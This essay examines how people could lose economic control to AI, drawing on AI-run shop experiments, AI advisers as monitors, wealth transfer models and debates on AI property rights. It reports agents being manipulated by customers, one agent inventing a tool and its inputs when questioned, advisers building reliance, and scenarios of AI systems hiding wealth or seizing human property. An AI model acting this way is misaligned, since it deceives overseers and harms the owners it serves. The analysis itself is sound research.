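### What happened when AI ran small businesses

A common reason for expecting owners to lose control is that they know little about their firms. Investors with shares in hundreds of companies can't follow any of them closely, while managers work on one company all day. Even now, owners can do little more than prevent the worst abuses. AI managers would be better informed than human ones, act faster, coordinate more easily with one another and work in new industries that investors find hard to understand. People might therefore lose practical control of firms before their share of wealth fell, while they still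 owned nearly all of them.

This argument is persuasive about *E*, but it doesn't establish the value of *a*. Patients know far less than their surgeons and usually benefit from their care. The conclusion that owners would lose out also requires assuming that AI managers' aims differ from the owners' aims, or wouldn't change when the owners' aims did. A few experiments offer early evidence on this, though the businesses are tiny and the owners unusually attentive.

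In 2025 Anthropic had its Claude model run a shop in its San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems by giving them businesses to run. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and more locations. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of several companies, probably including Anthropic's. In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a café in Stockholm and a San Francisco shop called Andon Market, which a Claude-based agent named Luna manages. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) describes the café.

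| Business | Money | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | Lost money | Restocked the shop and acted as its wholesaler |
| Office shops, second phase | Mostly stopped having loss-making weeks | Approved purchases, delivered goods and sorted out trouble with customers |
| Seven vending machines | Over $14,000 in sales but no meaningful profit | Intervened regularly |
| Andon Market | Down $62,000 after four months, from a start of $100,000 | Employed the staff, read messages and reviewed a dismissal |
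| Stockholm café | Over $5,700 in sales within weeks, but less than $5,000 of its budget left | Made and served the coffee |

The figure for Andon Market comes from a New York Times report relayed in Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts the rent at $7,500 a month, so four months' rent would be nearly half the loss if it was paid from the same account.

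The owners wanted profit, and the AI managers often agreed to pursue it but then did something else. During the first phase, an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent announced that it would end discount codes but offered them again within days. Another agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

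These managers were eager to please almost anyone and poor at telling who was in charge. One set up its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman. Another announced that an Anthropic employee had been elected the shop's chief executive, after a colleague made unsupported claims about how people had voted. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of these problems. In such cases, owners can lose control of a firm without the AI system gaining any power, because customers direct the firm instead.

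Poor business sense also accounts for some of the losses. *KiranaBench* (2026) compared several openly available models with a simple scripted shopkeeper in a simulated Indian neighbourhood shop. The scripted shopkeeper earned 103,434 rupees in 30 days, while the best model averaged 13,683. With no manager, the shop lost 114,995 rupees. Two models lost even more because they kept ordering goods they couldn't sell. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, as they did in the second phase of Project Vend. That would raise *e*, but it wouldn't by itself raise *E* or *a*.

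How often people stepped in is harder to establish. Andon Labs says it intervenes regularly with the vending machines, and Anthropic says its agents needed "a great deal of human support", but neither gives a number. The accounts of Andon Market conflict. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, the AI manager wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asked "the Board" when it got stuck. But Andon Labs said its people intervene only over illegal or unethical decisions, according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*.

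The shop's first dismissal doesn't fit that rule. Luna had written an attendance policy and forgotten it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. People then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lateness is neither illegal nor unethical, so the owners were intervening in ordinary management. An employee told the Times that she has to "boss the boss" more than usual, and The Next Web reports that every important decision so far had followed a human prompt.

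Owners who depend on an AI manager's own account of its work may also be misled. At one vending machine, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping basket and stopped before payment. When an Andon Labs employee questioned it, the agent made up a name and a list of inputs for the tool. The employee could challenge the story because his company had built the system, an advantage that few shareholders would have. However, Andon Labs had not seen any agent refuse maintenance or a shutdown, or seek more power than would be expected of an agent running a business.

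### Using AI advisers to check AI managers

Owners could hire an AI adviser to go through the manager's records, compare its prices with the market and report anything that conflicts with their wishes. The adviser could work as fast as the manager and serve thousands of small shareholders who would never pay for an investigation on their own. This is the best reply to the argument that owners know too little to direct the manager, because it accepts that they know very little and gives them another source of knowledge.

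Extending Aghion and Tirole's formula shows what the reply depends on. The uninformed owner with a self-serving manager (*a* = 0.1) had an expected benefit of 0.12*B*. An adviser that is informed 90% of the time, and whose recommendations the owner follows when it is informed, raises the benefit to 0.91*B* if its interests match the owner's perfectly. If the adviser is as self-serving as the manager, the benefit stays at about 0.12*B*. If a self-serving adviser overrules a good manager (*a* = 0.9), the benefit falls from 0.89*B* to 0.20*B*. Unless owners can verify what the adviser tells them, they depend on the AI adviser instead of the AI manager.

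Owners need to trust an adviser less when it points to evidence they can check, such as two invoices for the same delivery. But it can't give them similar proof that a ten-year lithium contract is wise. The reply also assumes that the adviser doesn't share the manager's mistakes, which Project Vend gives some reason to doubt. Anthropic appointed a second agent as chief executive to stop its AI shopkeeper from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Both agents used the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. Requiring the shopkeeper to research prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more.

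An adviser from another developer might make different mistakes, but it would still need access to the facts. To save money, Andon Labs has its AI overseers read only short stretches of its agents' messages, and it acknowledges that the overseers often can't tell whether an agent is being truthful. It also has another model read the longer history from time to time.

People may find it hard to judge how good their adviser is. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees, who had no say once bargaining began. In two of the four versions of the market, each person was randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06, where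 4 meant fair to both sides. Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices. The trial was small, and it involved volunteers at an AI company trading for low sums. But a shareholder with a weaker adviser would be in much the same position, and would see only the deals the adviser made.

### Whether people keep checking

Even a good system of checks works only while people use it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, owners have a reason to check less as their agents improve, and habit may have the same effect. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks an AI assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone.

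Oberman models reliance as the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, reliance fades by a fraction δ and grows by a fraction η of whatever independence is left:

new reliance = (1 − δ) × old reliance + η × (1 − old reliance)

With illustrative values of 0.02 for δ and 0.1 for η, someone who starts out fully independent follows the advice 65% of the time after twelve rounds, and eventually 83% of the time. Oberman's main result is that an adviser rewarded for the user's approval does best in short relationships by simply answering questions, and in longer ones by building up reliance first. In one worked example, building reliance first becomes the better policy when the relationship lasts sixteen rounds instead of fifteen. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, and an outside cap on its influence limits how much control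 the person can lose. Neither measure restores control already lost through earlier advice.

This is a mathematical argument, and it leaves out people who use advice to form better plans of their own. Evidence from workplaces is thinner. According to research by the consultancy BCG, reported in Fortune (2026), people who worked with AI tools that companies present as employees became lazier because they felt they could shift accountability to the software. This is relevant to how carefully people check, but repeated counts of how often the same people examined or overrode an AI system's decisions would measure a fall in checking over time more directly.

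Project Vend comes closer to showing a change over time. Anthropic's staff spent months trying to trick the AI shopkeeper, which exposed many of its weaknesses, but then they eased off. Anthropic thought the novelty might be fading, and noted that an AI-run business in the office had come to seem normal. It therefore let Wall Street Journal reporters try the system in their newsroom. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The system still had serious faults when Anthropic's staff eased off.

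## Whether people would keep their share of ownership

Even if owners could direct their AI-managed firms perfectly, they would lose influence if AI systems came to own most firms. AI systems currently own nothing. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that an AI agent is a company's property, that the company may delete it, and that anyone can break a deal with it without penalty. People therefore start with 100% of the world's wealth, however unequally they divide it.

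### Living as owners

In the optimistic view, people could stop working and live on profits, rent and interest. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger and share prices kept pace, a family with $10,000 in shares would have $10 million. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* compares the possible gains to a new Industrial Revolution. People in 2100 might then see the people of 2025 as poor and short-lived, much as people in 1975 saw those of 1800.

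Each person's share of the total might stop changing. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers, earn the same return and so keep the same share permanently. The essay is skeptical, partly because governments could tax wealth, large families would split fortunes, and some people would save more than others. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, an extreme case, someone who invested half of a $50,000 public payment would have $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent it all would have nothing left until the next payment. Such differences matter enormously to anyone who starts with no shares, but they only move wealth from some people to others, so humanity's total share stays the same.

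### How wealth could pass to AI systems

Critics reply that owning all of today's capital would not guarantee that people own future capital. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital mostly meant farmland. Factories, canals and railways then earned far more than land did, and the people who built them became richer than the landowners. AI could likewise create kinds of assets that nobody can buy today.

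Investing broadly through index funds might not preserve people's share of ownership. These funds hold shares in every company on a list, but the lists mainly cover large firms that already trade on a stock exchange. In a fast-changing economy, much of the growth happens in firms too young to be listed, and some of these never need outside investment because they fund their growth from profits. An AI-run firm that needed little more than rented computing power could do the same, leaving outside investors no shares to buy.

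Owners may also fail to collect all the income their capital makes possible. If the owners of a data centre rent computing power to AI agents at $10 an hour, an agent that can earn $15 in that hour keeps $5. To collect the full $15, the owners would have to know what each agent could earn and charge exactly that much. Feudal landlords came close, because a field's yield was predictable and tenants had few alternatives, but earnings in a new industry are much harder to predict. If the agents invested what they kept, they would build up capital of their own.

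The agent gets the $5 only if it is allowed to keep it, and under present law the money belongs to whoever owns the agent, just as the founder's shares in a self-financed start-up belong to a person. New industries have often moved wealth from old owners to new ones, but this would reduce the human share only if some of the new owners weren't human. AI systems might hold wealth without any legal right to it, for example by keeping cryptocurrency in an account that nobody else could open, or by persuading someone to hold shares on their behalf. They could hold far more if the law let them own property.

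### The landed aristocracy

Critics compare people living off capital in an AI-run economy to landed aristocrats. The aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and were well placed to invest in railways and factories, but they still lost their dominance.

Evidence from Britain only partly fits this comparison. According to *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), historians had largely blamed the aristocrats' decline on their dependence on rents, lavish living and disdain for commerce, and thought falling farmland values from the 1870s had made it worse. Probate records, which list what people owned when they died, suggest the decline came later. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* reports that the average wealth of British peers peaked at over £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the 20th century, well over a century after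 the first factories opened, and later fell to about £5 million. The fall began between the world wars and had no clear link to farmland prices. Some of it may be due to tax avoidance, since the top rate of estate tax was around 80% in the 1950s, which gave rich families good reason to hide what they owned.

British aristocrats were, on average, still very rich long after the Industrial Revolution, but their share of the country's wealth could still have fallen. A peer whose fortune stayed the same while the economy grew tenfold would have a tenth of his original share. Other English families also lost their advantages slowly. Between 1858 and 2012, the link between parents' and children's wealth was strong enough that a family with ten times the average wealth could expect to have about 1.5 to 1.7 times the average five generations later.

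Family settlements often prevented British landowners from selling land, whereas a modern shareholder can move into a new industry in an afternoon. But the landowners' children could marry the industrialists who overtook them, an advantage people might lack in an AI-run economy. In countries where aristocrats lost nearly everything, such as Russia, the cause was usually revolution or land reform rather than gradual dilution. This history shows that a class can stay comfortable while its share of wealth and power shrinks. It is much weaker evidence that economic growth alone will take away what the class owns.

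### How fast the share would fall

Even a small, steady transfer of wealth to AI systems can greatly reduce people's share of ownership over time. Suppose 1% of everything people own passes to AI systems in each period, and capital grows at the same rate whoever owns it. After *n* periods people own 0.99^*n* of the total, which falls to one half after about 69 periods.

A leak of 1% of the growth is much slower. If capital doubles each period and 1% of the growth on human capital leaks, every $100 that people own becomes $199 instead of $200. Their share is multiplied by 0.995 each time and takes about 138 doublings to halve. If 10% of the growth leaks, $100 becomes $190 and the share halves in about 14 doublings. In general, if capital grows by a fraction *g* and a fraction *l* of the growth on human capital leaks, then:

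new share = old share × (1 + (1 − *l*)*g*) / (1 + *g*)

The table starts with people owning everything and assumes that they reinvest all they keep.

| Part of the growth that leaks | Doublings until the human share halves | Human share after ten doublings | Human wealth after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 95% | 974 times the start |
| 10% | 14 | 60% | 613 times the start |
| 50% | Between 2 and 3 | 6% | 58 times the start |

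At 3% growth a year, capital doubles about every 23 years, so 14 doublings would take more than three centuries. In an AI-run economy that doubled every year, they would take 14 years. People would be vastly richer in every row of the table, as in the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the table doesn't measure how much land or energy their money would buy.

Nobody knows how large the leak would be. Some critics suggest that existing owners now capture less than half of the value that growth creates, which would correspond to the last row. But the rest now goes to other people, so we can infer little from the figure about how much would go to AI systems.

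How much people spend also matters. Suppose AI systems own 1% of all capital, all capital earns 10% a year and nothing leaks. If people spend 3% of their wealth each year and AI systems reinvest everything, people's capital grows by 7% a year and AI capital by 10%, so AI systems own half of all capital after about 166 years. If AI systems started with nothing and could never acquire any capital, people would still own all the remaining capital, however much they spent.

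### If people have equally good AI

Paul Christiano's essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a reason to expect people to keep roughly the share they start with. Suppose unaligned AI systems, which pursue aims of their own, control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the rest. People could then be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If every group can copy whatever the AI systems do to gain influence, each should on average do as well as they do, and people should end up with about 99% of the influence. People could do this because aligned AI systems would invest, invent and bargain for them.

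Christiano treats the assumption as an approximation and devotes much of the essay to ways it could fail. If building an aligned system is much harder than building an unaligned one, people can't copy a rival that builds the most capable AI it can. People also need food, clean air and safety, so threats to these hurt them more than they hurt software. Someone might persuade them to want something else, or to give their resources away. Unaligned systems might take risks that people wouldn't, and might cooperate against people more easily than people can stay united.

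People also want things other than long-run influence. If they put only a tenth of their 99% share towards that influence, and the AI systems put in all of their 1%, the AI systems would account for about 9% of the total effort. Owning shares through an index fund wouldn't prevent this, because many people would reasonably prefer a good life now to a larger share of the distant future.

### Whether AI systems would respect human property

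These calculations assume that AI systems acquire property by trading and investing, but the systems might seize it instead. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems would be less likely to do this if they owned property themselves. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.

Guive Assadi's argument starts from the fact that complex economies depend on secure property. The other 49 American states could change the constitution and divide up Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would fear being next and stop working and investing. He also cites Russia's attempt to abolish most private property between 1918 and 1921. He says in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. War was also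 wrecking the Russian economy in those years, so expropriation can't account for the whole collapse.

Assadi pictures a future with many kinds of AI systems that have different abilities. If the strongest of them robbed people because people had become useless, the weaker ones would expect the same treatment once newer systems replaced them. They might strike, demand higher wages or destroy their own computers. People would therefore be safe even if nobody needed their work.

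Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, questioned whether AI systems would fear this, since they could agree to rob only those who produce nothing, or upgrade themselves so that they never became obsolete. The strongest systems might also gain by seizing the weaker ones' computers to run copies of themselves. Assadi replied that technical progress and changing fashions would keep making older systems obsolete, and that small, cheap systems would always be useful for simple jobs. These replies are plausible, but they leave people safe only if AI systems remain diverse, expect to become obsolete, and include weaker ones that can deter robbery.

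The argument fails if a single AI system becomes far more powerful than everything else, because it would have nobody to reassure. In early 2026, Assadi put the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at 5–10%. He expected AI systems to join the economy gradually, partly because they still struggled with tasks such as booking flights, though that evidence is already dated.

People could also lose their share if AI systems became able to coordinate a sudden change in the rules. The systems might agree to take all human property on a certain day, never touch one another's, and prove to each other that they would keep the agreement. Assadi doubts that they could prove this, because even an AI system's own developers can't read its intentions from its code. The systems could jointly build another AI to enforce the agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it. He thinks the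 danger is greatest if a separate and much more advanced society of AI systems suddenly confronts humanity, as British settlers confronted the people of Tasmania. In an economy that mixes people and AI systems, he expects their relationship to be more like that between Amazon and someone selling ice cream on a beach, who differ hugely in sophistication but respect each other's property.

Some past expropriations also stopped at a clear line. In 1865 the United States abolished slavery without compensating most slaveholders, and owners of railways and factories didn't conclude that they would be next. After the Second World War, Japan made landlords sell most of their tenanted farmland for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless, and its economy then grew rapidly for decades. Both changes were far more just than robbing humanity would be, but they suggest that investors can tolerate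 a large expropriation if they are confident that it won't reach them. The line between humans and AI systems is very clear. Assadi answers that giving AI systems rights would make them less likely to divide the world along that line.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein also want AI systems to have rights, but their argument relies on the gains from trade. They propose letting capable AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue anyone who harms them. The proposal is meant to protect humans, so it doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

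One model begins with people and AI systems whose aims conflict. If the two sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. A treaty wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

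Small contracts are easier to enforce. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could step in if either side failed to deliver. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades each side has more than 5,000, so both do better by trading peacefully than by attacking.

This result depends on both sides being patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing future gains less than present ones, and expect it only to increase the number of trades needed. But if each side values the next trade at a fraction *d* of the present one, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds the 5,000 prize for attacking only if *d* is above 0.9994. AI systems that traded a thousand times a year could meet this condition even if they valued a gain one year away at only 55% of a gain today. If they traded once a year, they would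 have to be almost perfectly patient. The model also keeps the prize fixed, although successful trade would make people richer and so increase what an attacker could take.

Trade also requires people to have something to sell. They could sell their land and other resources, but only once. For trade to last, their work would have to stay valuable, and Salib and Goldstein think it could even if AI systems were better at everything. They give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it, because she would lose $500 in fees by doing it herself. If chips were the scarce resource, AI systems might similarly pay people to look after their servers. If energy were scarce, AI systems might do better to take the power supply and let people starve, because people need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept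 that their proposal would fail in that case, or if AI systems became so powerful that they would lose almost nothing by attacking.

Even if giving AI systems rights prevented conflict with people, it might not protect people's share of ownership. A reader of the online post *AI rights for human safety* asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends largely on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods.

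In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. If AI systems instead had a 95% chance of winning, they could expect 76% from fighting and people could expect 4%, so both sides would prefer peace only if people held between 4% and 24%. A bargain based on the balance of power could therefore keep people alive and rich while they lost most of what they owned.

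Salib and Goldstein would limit the rights for this reason. They would deny AI systems any right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private, and could forbid them to buy weapons or political influence. The limits would also slow the growth of AI-owned wealth, if people could enforce them.

Letting AI systems own property would allow wealth to pass from people to AI systems, which a ban would prevent. People might still be better off with 60% of the wealth under laws that AI systems want to defend than with 100% under laws that AI systems have strong reasons to break. How much people gave up would depend partly on how much of their wages AI systems kept. On AXRP, Filan suggested that companies would stop building AI systems that could keep their own earnings. Assadi replied that companies could train systems that willingly hand over most of their wages,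 or that the law could give the creators a share. The AI systems could invest whatever they kept.

### Companies that people own and AI systems run

People could also keep legal ownership of companies that AI systems run. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose such a company, called an algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. A public register would record its owners, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate that the owners had entrusted to an AI manager. The main purpose is to establish who is responsible when one of millions of AI agents causes harm.

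All of an A-corp's profits formally belong to people, but some of its wealth could still pass to AI managers. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might pay these managers a salary by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own aims. Owners could also take all the money out as dividends and close the company, but only if they knew enough about it to judge when to do so.

Arbel and colleagues respond to the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They argue that the profits from automation must go to someone, and that without A-corps they might go to a few AI developers. They add that governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds, and that voters could limit their size or keep them out of critical industries. The comparison with a few developers is fair, but the rest of the reply assumes that elected governments would still have real power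 over the economy.

The law in some places already comes close to allowing companies controlled by software. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that make decisions by algorithm. The legal scholars Lynn LoPucki and Shawn Bayern have argued that software could control a company through ordinary legal forms. A ban on AI systems owning property might therefore be easier to get around than it sounds.

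### Losing property within the law

People could also lose property without anyone breaking the law. Suppose a family owns a house worth $400,000 and pays 1% of its value in tax each year. If AI-run firms wanted the land and bid its value up to $20 million, the tax would rise from $4,000 to $200,000. The family could pay if its other investments had grown as quickly, but with no wages and few shares it would have to sell. It would get a high price, but land elsewhere might have become just as expensive.

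Governments could take property more directly. Salib and Goldstein observe that states rarely tax foreign companies and immigrants into ruin, even though neither can freely vote, because the state would lose what they contribute. People who no longer contributed anything would lack this protection for their property, because the state wouldn't need them as taxpayers. They might still have the vote, but most aristocrats also had it when they lost their estates.

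The power to tax could also help people keep their share. Suppose that after ten doublings with a 10% leak, people own 60% of all capital and AI systems own 40%. If the leak continued, taxing AI-owned capital at about 7% at each further doubling and giving the proceeds to people would hold the human share at 60%. Astral Codex Ten says voters who reject wealth taxes today would quite likely accept them once growth no longer depended on human capitalists. Taxing AI owners would be easiest before they had enough wealth to resist.

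## The bargaining power people have because the economy needs them

A tax on AI owners protects people only if the government wants to collect it and pass the money on. One dependable reason governments and firms consider people's wishes is that they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. They might not need these in an AI-run economy.

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) argued that A has power over B to the extent that B depends on A. B's dependence grows with how much B wants what A supplies, and shrinks as it becomes easier for B to get it elsewhere. Emerson's account explains the source of the power that Dahl measures by subtracting probabilities.

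Suppose the bakers at a bakery go on strike and the owner loses $10,000 a day. She should be willing to pay them up to that much more a day to get them back. If she could rent baking robots for $4,000 a day more than the bakers' wages, the strike would cost her at most $4,000 a day. The bakers would have lost more than half their bargaining power, even though their work was as good as before. They would lose it even if she never rented the robots, as long as they knew she could.

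The bakers also depend on the owner for wages. Emerson describes four ways to balance an unequal relationship. The weaker side can learn to want less of what the stronger side supplies, or find another source of it. The stronger side can come to care more about something the weaker side offers, such as respect. Or the weaker side can form a coalition that leaves the stronger side with no one else to turn to, as workers do when they join a union. A bakers' union can stop the owner from hiring other bakers, but robots can't join it, so the owner could still use them instead.

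### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend this kind of reasoning from single workplaces to whole societies. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
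3. If they come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one system makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
6. If all of them drift together, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the end perhaps unable to survive.

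People influence the government deliberately when they vote, but they also influence it by going to work, usually without meaning to. Because hospitals need nurses, for example, the government has a reason to pay for nursing schools and to listen when nurses complain. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this second kind of influence because they have never lived without it.

A state needs taxes, which grow when people are educated and productive. It needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd or may stand aside while others overthrow the government. It also needs officials and judges, who use their own judgment when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the work of Charles Tilly, argue that states extended schooling and political rights largely because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. AI could eventually do the work of taxpayers,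 soldiers and officials. Even harmful ideologies have so far needed living followers, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without any followers.

All of this can happen without anyone intending it. Firms have reasons to automate besides the competition that Dean Ball describes. For example, they pay social security contributions for employees but not for programs. Students may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave firms short of skilled people and give them another reason to automate.

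Attempts to repair one system can weaken another. Suppose wages disappear, and the government taxes AI-run firms to pay everyone an income. The payments prevent poverty, but people now depend on the government for money, and the government no longer depends on them for taxes. In Emerson's terms, this shifts power from people to the government.

The result might be relative or absolute disempowerment, the two outcomes introduced earlier. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but have less influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and communications have in some ways never been richer, but who have little influence in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people might be outbid for land and energy, and might also account for so little spending that firms stopped maintaining the supply chains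 that feed them. Food might become expensive even if entertainment stayed cheap.

The step from relative to absolute disempowerment needs more support than the earlier steps. A family that owns farmland can eat even if it has no say over the rest of the economy, so absolute disempowerment would also require people to lose their property or the protection of the law. An earlier step has a gap too, because even if dependence helped to make institutions serve people, habit, law or conviction might keep them doing so after the dependence ends. Kulveit and colleagues can't point to a society that has stopped needing people altogether. But economists can estimate how far the need for labour might fall, and political scientists have studied governments that rely less than most on taxing their people.

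### How a labour share near zero can leave wages intact

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means the knowledge of how to do every kind of useful work with computers and the machines they control. For each kind of work, a number α gives the amount of computing power, or compute, needed to match one unit of human labour:

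work done = human labour + compute used / α

The model's two main premises are that AGI makes α finite for every kind of work, so enough compute can replace anyone, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price soars if it doesn't. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or perhaps academic economics, can stay fixed in amount and moderate in price while the economy keeps growing.

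Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. If only people grew food, for instance, the harvest would stay roughly fixed while everything else expanded, and food would become more valuable until it was worth using compute to grow it. This limits what people can expect from comparative advantage, which Salib and Goldstein illustrate with a tax lawyer who leaves her tax return to an accountant because her own hours are scarce. An AI economy whose compute keeps growing will at some point do both the lawyer's job and the accountant's. The accountant still earns something, because each hour she works frees compute for other uses, but the economy no longer depends on her work.

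If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is:

output = *A* × (compute + the compute it would take to replace all human workers)

Here *A* is the output that one more unit of compute produces. A worker earns *A* times the compute needed to do the most demanding work that worker can do. People in supplementary jobs that firms haven't automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate those jobs. Wages therefore stop rising with output, and labour's share of income tends to zero even though no one's pay falls.

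As an illustration, suppose that replacing all human workers would take 100 units of compute, and that each unit produces $1 trillion a year.

| Units of compute | Output | Total wages | Labour share | Output lost if half of all workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 trillion | $100 trillion | 50% | 25% |
| 900 | $1,000 trillion | $100 trillion | 10% | 5% |
| 9,900 | $10,000 trillion | $100 trillion | 1% | 0.5% |

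The last column shows the effect on bargaining power. In a standard model of an economy without AGI, workers and machines multiply each other's output, so if everyone stopped work, output would fall to zero even if the labour share were only 50%. In Restrepo's model, machines' output adds to workers' output and doesn't depend on it, so a general strike would reduce total output by exactly the labour share. This is a long-run result, and a sudden strike would reduce output by more until machines could take over the strikers' tasks.

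Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. If replacing a person took as much compute as a brain, eight billion people would equal the computing capacity of between 80,000 and 8 million times all of today's computers. Compute would have to double between 23 and 30 times before the formula gave a labour share of 1%. The share would reach 1% sooner if AI systems could do most jobs with far less compute than a brain, and later if they needed more.

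Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they could earn more by moving to a zone without AGI and producing as they used to, in an efficient market they would already be doing so. But the argument fails if production also needs land or energy, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that wages and rents together would still rise. That total could rise even if wages fell, so it is reassuring for most people only if they own some of the land.

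The labour share might not approach zero if people wanted some things because a human provided them. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human, for example with an AI therapist that is always available and has complete information about its patient. If some customers never accepted a substitute, and spent more and more on human work as they grew richer, workers could keep a sizeable share of income. They still might not have much power, because a strike by concert pianists, for example, wouldn't force a government to negotiate.

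Some workers could gain bargaining power before the economy stops needing them. If AI did everything needed to build a data centre except the wiring, electricians could hold up the whole project and demand higher pay. In Restrepo's model, the wages of such workers drop suddenly if a technical advance automates their last task when compute is already plentiful. If compute is scarce, firms automate the work gradually and wages change smoothly. In either case, people might do best to bargain for lasting rights while production still depends on their work.

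### Governments that live on oil

A rentier state gets much of its income from foreign payments, usually for oil, instead of from taxing its people. If governments respect people largely because they need their taxes, rentier states should be less democratic than others.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He controlled for each country's income, the Muslim share of its population, whether it belonged to the group of rich industrial countries, and how democratic it had been five years earlier. By his main estimate, a country whose fuel exports equalled 40% of its national income scored about 1.4 points lower on a ten-point democracy scale than a similar country with no fuel exports. Exports of other minerals had an effect of about the same size.

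Ross considered three explanations, all of which could apply to income from AI. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so fewer people demand a say. It can also pay for stronger security forces. And growth based on oil may not create a large class of educated workers with specialised skills, who elsewhere have used their bargaining power against elites.

Oil exporters may differ from other countries in ways that these controls missed. When Ross added fixed effects, which remove all lasting differences between countries, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, built on this kind of objection by following 53 resource-reliant countries over time, using data they assembled going back to 1800. On their reading of the graphs, eight countries became less democratic as their dependence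 on resources grew, 19 became more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

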